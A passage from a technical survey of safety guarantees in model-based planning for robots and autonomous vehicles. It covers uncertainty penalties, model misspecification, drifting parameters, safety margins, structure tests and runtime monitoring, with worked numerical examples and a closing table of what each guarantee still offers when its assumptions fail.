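This penalty is usually too large to be useful. Ma and colleagues tested CAP on a grid with 64 squares. If there are four actions and δ is 0.1, the formula gives a penalty u of about 8.6/√n, so reducing u to 0.1 takes about 7,400 trials of every action in every square. The experiment collected 15,000 samples in total, an average of about 59 for each of the 256 combinations of square and action.

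Ma and colleagues therefore use κ/√n and adjust κ during training:

new κ = κ + η × (measured cost − C)

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty rises after the real cost exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare. CAP never exceeded the limit in 100 simulated grids, whereas versions with a fixed κ of 0.1 or less sometimes did. Ma and colleagues see this as confirmation of their theorem, but the experiment tested the tuned penalty, not the one in the proof.

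For larger problems, CAP uses the same standard deviations as MOPO, or the disagreement between several networks if the input consists of images. A simulated running robot exceeded its speed limit in fewer than two of 100 training episodes. CAP can reduce violations, but it needs real ones to detect that its penalty is too small. Such violations may be acceptable when they cause wear on a motor, but not when they cause collisions with people.

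### Why the practical penalties prove less

All these methods replace the proven limit on the model error with an estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual estimate as disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Their predictions should agree where there was enough training data and differ where there was not.

But networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. Suppose four networks have learned braking from recordings on dry roads, and the car then drives onto ice. All four may predict that it will stop within 10 metres when it needs 40. Their disagreement is then close to zero, so the planner applies almost no penalty to a plan that ends in a crash. Raising λ doesn't help, since it multiplies a number close to zero. The standard deviations in MOPO have a similar problem, because they partly measure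 how much the recorded outcomes varied, which may be very little on dry roads.

A designer could compare the disagreement with measured prediction errors, as conformal prediction does, but the resulting guarantee would cover only conditions like those in the measurements.

Total variation is also a poor measure for machines whose motion is nearly deterministic. Suppose a model predicts that a car will stop at exactly 10.0 metres, but it always stops at 10.1. The predicted and true distributions don't overlap, so the total-variation distance is 1, its maximum, for an error of 10 centimetres. With γ = 0.9, a valid penalty would be 9, far more than any reward.

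Yu and colleagues base an alternative penalty on the distance between the predicted and real states. If the true value changes by at most L per metre, a prediction error of r metres requires a penalty of only γLr. They note that this assumption generally cannot be verified when learning from recordings. It is also false near obstacles, where a few centimetres can decide whether the car crashes and loses all later reward.

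Even a valid penalty bounds only the average reward, whereas the interval method of Leurent and colleagues gives a bound for every run. If a model correctly predicts that a plan will crash in 1% of runs, there is no model error to penalise, and the planner may choose it because its average reward is high.

Limiting the expected cost helps, but discounting weakens the limit. Suppose a collision costs 1 and the expected discounted cost is at most C. A collision at or before step h contributes at least γʰ to the total, so

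probability of a collision by step h ≤ C/γʰ

With C = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this allows a collision probability of up to 3.5% over twelve steps.

A limit of zero would rule out collisions, but any positive penalty would then put a plan over the limit. If too few of the sampled plans meet the limit, CAP's search keeps those with the lowest penalised cost, which may still be unsafe. Ma and colleagues used a limit of zero in a racing task with camera images, where the car was never supposed to skid, but it skidded in 93 of 200 training episodes. Cars trained with the three model-free methods skidded in 101 to 196 episodes over the same amount of driving. CAP's update could only raise κ in this task, because the measured cost was never below the limit.

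### Safe planning in a learned world model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, survey 163 works related to the safety of *world models*, learned models that predict the results of actions. They distinguish four levels of evidence: how accurate the predictions are, how they affect the planner's choices, what happens when the machine acts, and whether the system stays safe over long use and after updates. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. For example, better calibrated predictions may, but need not, lead to safer plans. A planner that finds no violations in its model can still be unsafe if the model leaves out the relevant event.

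The benchmark results for MOPO, MOReL and conservative Q-learning come from running simulated machines, and they measure reward, not safety. The tests of CAP were also run only in simulation, but they count actual safety violations. None of these experiments covers long-term use.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, from November 2026, tests how often a planner causes violations when it enforces safety only in the learned model. A simulated robot has to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones or, in the harder of two tasks, touching vases. The networks learn from a few thousand recorded runs. One of them estimates the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planner subtracts a safety margin from this estimate. The planner looks ten steps ahead and allows the remaining distance to shrink by at most 5% at each step. The margin is the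 same everywhere, with no extra penalty for uncertain predictions.

The planner starts from a plan found by random sampling and improves it by solving a series of simpler optimisation problems. In the main comparison, 21% of its episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each of two planners that used only sampling and took about the same time. The difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the comparison included all six learned models. Without the sampled starting plan, 58% of episodes ended in a violation.

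A larger margin helped only while the robot still had room to move. In the easier task, increasing it from 0 to 0.5 metres reduced violations from 57% to 7% of episodes, but the robot also earned much less reward than with a margin of 0.1 metres. In the harder task, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres. At that margin, the planner often could not find a plan that met the constraint, even in the model.

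With margins of at least 0.1 metres, 93% to 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps after a plan that broke the constraint in the model. The planner executed such plans because it had found nothing better and had no fallback. A violation followed within ten steps about 3% of the time after these plans, compared with 0.04% after plans that met the constraint in the model.

A penalty for uncertain predictions might have kept the robot out of some of these situations, but it cannot provide a safe action once the planner has none left. Only 12 of 720 episodes ended with the robot entering a hazard even though every recent plan had passed the safety test in the model.

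## Which guarantees remain when the assumptions fail

The guarantees hold as long as the real system lies inside the uncertainty set, even if the nominal model is badly wrong. Suppose the planner allows for friction between 0.5 and 1.5 and its nominal model uses 1. If the real friction is 0.55, the nominal model is far off, but every guarantee still holds. At 0.45, the nominal model is only slightly worse, but the real system lies outside the set, which is called *misspecification*. The plan may then earn less than its surrogate value, and it may lead to a collision.

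*Trust-Calibrated Certified Repair for Physics-Constrained Decisions under Localized Model Misspecification* (2026) uses the term *false safety* for a decision that is safe in the model but unsafe in reality. A check that uses only the model can't detect this, because it relies on the same wrong description as the decision.

When a model is wrong, more data can make its guarantees fail more often. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) demonstrates this for the reliability of AI agents. It used a Gaussian model to compute a 95% confidence lower bound on the probability that every part of a task succeeds. When the model was right, 94% to 96% of the bounds were valid at every sample size. When it was wrong, 36% were valid with 250 samples and 1% with 2,000, because the additional data narrowed the interval around a wrong value. The statistics that the model used were the same in both cases,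 so they could not be used to detect the error.

### When a wrong set is still pessimistic enough

Planning can still be safe when the real system lies outside the model set. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that safety only requires the worst prediction to be at least as bad as the real outcome, for every state and action the planner may use.

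For example, a machine that starts coasting at 1 metre per second with friction θ travels 1/θ metres before it stops. For friction between 0.5 and 1.5, the planner predicts 0.67 to 2 metres. If the real friction is 2, the machine stops after 0.5 metres, so it can't hit an obstacle that the plan stops short of. But if it had to coast 0.6 metres to clear a crossing, it would stop in the path of other traffic. Whether an error is safe therefore depends on the task, and checking the condition requires knowledge of the real system.

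### How the real system can leave the set

#### A wrong equation

Suppose drag slows an underwater machine by 0.1v², where v is its speed, but the planner assumes θv. At 5 metres per second, both formulas give 2.5 metres per second squared if θ is 0.5, so measurements at that speed shrink the planner's set of possible θ values around 0.5. The planner then predicts that the machine will coast to a stop within 10 metres. The machine actually covers about 18 metres in the first ten seconds and is still moving.

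When none of the candidate models is correct, the best-fitting one depends on how the designer collected the data. Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli (2026), in *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set*, prove this for linear systems and a finite list of candidates. The best-fitting candidate has the smallest weighted squared error, where errors count more in directions that the data excite more strongly.

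Suppose the real friction is 0.5 in both directions. Candidate A assumes 0.5 along x and 0.9 along y, and candidate B assumes 0.8 along x and 0.5 along y. If the average squared speed is 1 along x and 0.1 along y, the weighted errors are 0.016 for A and 0.09 for B, so A fits better. With equal speeds in both directions, B would fit better. Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli also show that the probability of missing the best-fitting candidate falls exponentially with the amount of data. In the first case, more data therefore makes the planner more likely to select A, which predicts that a machine coasting along y at 1 metre per second will stop after 1.1 metres, when the real distance is 2 metres.

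#### Larger disturbances

In the earlier scalar example, raising the largest push from 0.1 to 0.15 widens the long-run range from ±0.2 to ±0.3. Friction limits the increase because it keeps pulling the state back. No such force acts on the position of a freely moving vehicle, so an unexpected acceleration of 0.05 metres per second squared displaces it by 3.6 metres in twelve seconds.

#### Drifting parameters

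The interval predictor remains valid under any parameter drift within the set, but the regression that built the set assumes constant parameters and gives old measurements the same weight as new ones.

In the friction example from the regression, suppose the real friction along x falls from 1 to 0.5 after 100 measurements at 1 metre per second. The set extends only 0.051 to either side of 1, so it immediately excludes the new value. After another 100 measurements, it is centred on 0.75 with a half-width of 0.037 and excludes both the old value and the new one. Ignoring random noise, the set contains the real friction again about 7,700 measurements after the change, or almost 13 minutes at ten measurements per second.

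If the planner intersects successive sets, as *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* does to prove recursive feasibility, the real value never returns.

*Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025) handles changing parameters on a spacecraft by using only recent measurements and enlarging the parameter set over time. Suppose friction changes by at most 0.01 per step and each measurement is accurate to 0.1. The current friction is within 0.1 of the latest measurement, but only within 0.2 of one from ten steps ago. For a prediction twelve steps ahead, the planner widens the current set by 0.12 on each side.

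Widening the uncertainty set to allow for drift can preserve recursive feasibility if the old plan already allowed for the widening and the planner intersects each new set with the widened old one. The resulting set then never exceeds what the old plan covered. The guarantee depends on the assumed limit on drift.

#### Changed conditions

*When Environments Shift* proposes larger prediction regions to keep conformal margins valid across a range of changed environments. It reports valid coverage in simulation for several kinds of change, but a change beyond that range can still invalidate the regions.

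The planner can also cause the change, as in the earlier example of pedestrians who react to a car. For this case, Binny and Dixit (2025) also recalibrate repeatedly in *Who Moved My Distribution?* and give conditions under which the process settles.

#### Objects missing from the model

Leurent gives the example of a tree or a package falling onto the road. The planner predicts a box for each known vehicle, so it has no box for either, and better parameter estimates would not create one.

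A known object can also disappear from the planner's internal state. In an example from Wang and colleagues' survey of world models, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle's location while approaching it. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Extra clearance can cover small errors outside the set. Suppose the real next state is always within ε of a state that some model in the set could have produced from the same starting state. Suppose also that the distance between two states grows by a factor of at most L per step when the same model, action and disturbance apply to both.

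Let eₙ be the distance between the real state and the nearest predicted state after n steps. One more step multiplies this distance by at most L and adds an error of at most ε:

eₙ₊₁ ≤ Leₙ + ε

If the prediction starts from the exact state, e₀ is 0, and repeated substitution gives

eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is 1, the limit is nε. Because the nearest model in the set may differ from step to step, the argument works for the interval predictor, which lets the parameters change, but not directly for a list of fixed models.

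With ε = 0.02 metres and L = 1.1, the deviation is at most 0.49 metres after 13 steps and may reach 0.56 metres after 14. A clearance of 0.5 metres therefore lasts 13 steps, just long enough for the twelve-step plans at the intersection. The growth factor matters more than the clearance:

| Growth factor L | Steps covered by 0.5 m | Steps covered by 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No limit | No limit |
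| 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 8 |

If L is below 1, the system damps its errors, and the deviation never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.2 metres for L = 0.9. Halving ε has the same effect as doubling the clearance. If two vehicles each have such errors, each can use only half the clearance between them, so 0.5 metres is enough for only eight steps with L = 1.1.

For smooth rewards, the guaranteed minimum also falls gradually. If the reward changes by at most 0.1 per metre, the minimum over twelve steps falls by less than 0.1 for the same ε and L. But a collision changes the reward abruptly, so this calculation applies only while some clearance remains.

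Replanning resets the deviation to zero because the planner measures the state again. However, the measured state may lie outside the old box, so the proof that a safe plan will always exist holds only if it includes the margin.

*Certify, Then Select* (2026) uses a similar margin to check motions proposed by a trained robot policy. Its theorem assumes that the robot stays within δ of its predicted position and that the hazard stays within a separate limit. Under these assumptions, every certified step is safe, regardless of how many candidates the program generates or how badly it ranks them. If only the hazard assumption holds, a certified step can fail only when the robot's prediction error exceeds the remaining clearance, which is at least δ. The method calibrates the hazard limit but not δ, so the bound on the robot's error is still an assumption.

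### Rejecting a model structure

Leurent and colleagues added a test in 2020 that can detect a wrong structure. The planner builds its parameter set from earlier measurements, then predicts the next rate of change for every parameter in the set, allowing for all disturbances and measurement errors within the assumed limits. If the next measurement lies outside the resulting range, the planner rejects the structure. With several state variables, the range is a polytope, and linear programming can check membership efficiently.

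For example, suppose friction lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the speed is 2 metres per second, and disturbance and measurement error together are at most 0.1. The measured acceleration should then be between −2.3 and −1.7, so a measurement of −1.2 contradicts the assumed model structure.

The planner can start with several structures and apply the tree search for finitely many models to all those the data have not contradicted. In the earlier example with 27 combinations of routes, nine remain once one vehicle's motion rules out two of its three routes. The published algorithm has no step for when the planner rejects every structure.

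The test requires hard limits on the measurement error, but the 2020 experiments used Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. If the designer sets the limits at three standard deviations, a correct structure has about a 93% chance of failing the test at least once in 1,000 independent measurements, even if the planner knows the parameters exactly. Wider limits reduce false alarms but let larger model errors go undetected.

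*Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (Modares, 2026) develops a test that limits the probability of a false alarm for linear systems with Gaussian noise of unknown size. Unlike the regression of Leurent and colleagues, it allows for noisy measurements of the state. The method estimates the model several times, each time using different past signals that are unrelated to the current noise. It needs at least two estimates because a single one can always fit its own conditions exactly, so it can't reveal a wrong structure. If no single model lies in the confidence sets of all the estimates, the data contradict the assumptions.

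#### What passing the test proves

An assumed structure can pass the test because the data don't cover conditions where it could fail. If the machine in water moves at a steady 5 metres per second, the structure passes however many measurements the machine takes, but those measurements don't show the drag at lower speeds.

When the machine starts to coast, the mismatch exceeds 0.2 metres per second squared after about 0.2 seconds. By then the machine has travelled about one metre, so it has 11 metres left to brake for an obstacle that was 12 metres away.

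A test may correctly detect a model error only after it is too late to act safely. Suppose a car on ice is driving at 10 metres per second and plans to brake at 5 metres per second squared. It expects to stop within 10 metres, so it accepts a plan that starts braking 12 metres before an obstacle. If the ice limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. The first measurement during braking contradicts the model, but by then the car can no longer stop in time.

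### Leurent's audit of the assumptions

In the conclusion of the thesis, Leurent writes that the safety results are "only worth as much as their underlying assumptions" and doubts that linear equations can accurately describe human behaviour. The model also leaves out large parts of the driving task.

Other assumptions fail even in Leurent's simulations. The other drivers do not keep changing lanes or braking behind someone, so the data do not keep providing information about all their parameters. The bound on lost performance also requires a smooth reward, but the reward jumps at a collision. These two failures invalidate that bound but not the proof that a plan is safe, which needs neither assumption. However, a nonlinear driver or a missing object does affect the safety proof.

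The lane-keeping controller's guarantee also requires the permitted region to contain the whole terminal set, which grows with the uncertainty. If the tyre friction is too uncertain, the terminal set may be wider than the lane, and the guarantee is unavailable for the limits the designer needs.

The thesis also gives no bound on the error from linearising the driving model. For a vehicle at 9 metres per second, a short calculation gives the errors from the linear approximations of sine and cosine alone:

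| Angle from the lane's direction | Error in forward speed | Error in sideways speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radians (6°) | 0.04 m/s | 0.001 m/s |
| 0.2 radians (11°) | 0.18 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 0.5 radians (29°) | 1.1 m/s | 0.19 m/s |

Over the two-second predictions in the highway simulation, a constant angle of 0.2 radians would shift the predicted position forward by about 0.36 metres. A designer could cover this error by treating it as an additional disturbance. If the angle is at most ψ radians and the speed is at most v, allowances of vψ²/2 for the forward speed and vψ³/6 for the sideways speed are enough. The planner would have to check that the predicted angles stay within the limit, and the other approximations in the steering model would need their own bounds.

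Leurent replies to these objections that designs based on sound principles often keep the desired properties even when their guarantees do not apply. The 2020 obstacle task gives some support for this claim. The robust planner's average loss still fell as it collected data, although the theorem that predicts this decrease did not apply. But the simulations used the same form of equation as the planner, so they provide no evidence about what happens when the model's structure is wrong.

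Leurent also notes that needing a proof can restrict the choice of model. A designer may have to use simple equations that permit a proof, even if a more complicated model would predict traffic better.

### Monitoring assumptions during operation

Recent work puts more emphasis on checking assumptions while the machine is running. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the assumptions behind detailed models typically fail in open environments, for example on deformable ground or in hostile traffic. It describes a move towards learned models combined with active monitoring.

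*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) lists four things to check before the machine acts on a prediction: whether the observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, whether the evidence supports the stated risk, and whether a backup action is available. A separate safety filter then accepts, changes or rejects the proposed action.

Some changes can be detected before the predictions go wrong. In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a monitor starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre when conditions leave the range that the designer tested, for example in extreme weather. A car that detects freezing rain could slow down before it needs to brake hard. The 2020 rejection test can't do this because it reacts only after a measurement contradicts the predictions. However, the monitor will miss changes in any condition that it doesn't measure.

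#### Backups that fail for the same reason

An alarm is useful only if the machine still has a safe action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that one failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. For example, a car's main plan and its emergency stop both assume that it can brake hard, so both can fail on ice. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a system that uses the same data and representations to predict and evaluate actions can make the same mistake in both tasks.

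A fallback should therefore depend on weaker assumptions than the main plan. An emergency stop that assumes braking of only 1 metre per second squared would still work on the ice, but a car at 10 metres per second would then need 50 metres of clear road ahead at all times.

#### Adapting the threshold and the margin

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adapts when a robot switches to a safe policy. A simple filter switches when the predicted safety of the next action falls below a fixed threshold. The new method compares each prediction with a value calculated from the next observation and uses the differences to adjust the switching rule. Both the prediction and the calculated value depend on a learned safety function, so an error in that function can affect both.

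Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, adjust the safety margin itself. Their simulated quadcopter flies in changing wind while a neural network updates its model. The program can't measure the disturbance directly, so it compares the measured motion with the predicted motion over the last planning horizon. The score S is the largest accumulated difference over any part of that period. After each comparison, the program updates a threshold q:

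new q = q + η(1 − α) if S exceeded q

new q = q − ηα otherwise

Here α is the permitted share of failures and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 10% and η = 0.1, the threshold rises by 0.09 after a failure and falls by 0.01 after a success, so it stays level on average when one prediction in ten fails. The rule works even if the errors change over time or depend on each other, as long as the scores have an upper limit.

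The controller needs a limit on the disturbance at every moment, but q limits only its accumulated effect. To derive the first limit from the second, Cherenson and Panagou assume that the disturbance changes at a rate of at most L_d. A disturbance that reaches size D then has an accumulated effect of at least D²/(2L_d), unless the horizon is too short for that effect to build up. If the accumulated effect is at most q, the disturbance is therefore at most √(2L_dq). A gust that builds faster than L_d can exceed the margin.

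The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to each flight or moment. Suppose stronger wind raises the score from 0.2 to 1.1 and the threshold starts at 0.2. It takes ten failures in a row for the threshold to reach 1.1. The program can judge a prediction only after its horizon has passed, so it keeps several thresholds and updates each one once per horizon. With a one-second horizon, the margin may be too small for about ten seconds. If scores never exceed 1.1, the formula guarantees a failure rate within one percentage point of the target only after 1,200 updates of each threshold, or 20 minutes.

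A larger margin can also leave the controller without a safe plan. Cherenson and Panagou assume that a safe plan always exists and suggest verifying this with a terminal safe set.

A designer can enlarge the margins only for the parts of a model that the data contradict. *Trust-Calibrated Certified Repair* does this for networks with many components, such as power lines. It uses operating data to identify components with wrong parameters while limiting the expected share of false discoveries. It then corrects those parameters and gives the components larger margins. This works only if the errors are confined to a few components and show up in the data.

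### What is left of each guarantee

The table shows the main assumptions behind each guarantee and what the planner can still rely on if they fail.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What is left without them |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate value never exceeds the robust value | The boxes contain every state that the models in the set can produce | An estimate that may be too high, even for the models in the set |
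| The real system earns at least the surrogate value | The boxes are correct, and the real parameters and disturbances lie in the set | A minimum for the modelled systems only |
| The plan avoids collisions up to its horizon | The real system lies in the set, the model includes every relevant object, and the check covers the time between steps | Clearance that lasts a limited number of steps if the errors are small, and no protection from missing objects |
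| The estimated set contains the real parameters with probability 1 − δ | The equation has the right form, the parameters are constant, and the noise meets the stated conditions | A set that may shrink around the wrong values |
| A safe plan exists at every replanning step | New predictions lie inside old ones, and every plan ends in a terminal safe set | The last accepted plan, as long as its own predictions remain correct |
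| The loss from caution has a known bound | The reward is smooth and the predicted boxes stay limited in size | The safety guarantees, but no bound on lost performance |
| A conformal margin covers a new run with the stated probability | The new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs | A record of past errors, or a long-run average if the margin adapts online |
| A penalised value never exceeds the true average value | The penalty covers the largest possible effect of model error | A cautious ranking of plans without a guaranteed minimum |
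| A failed consistency test proves that the structure is wrong | The parameter set is valid for the assumed structure, and the disturbances and noise stay within their limits | A warning that may be a false alarm |
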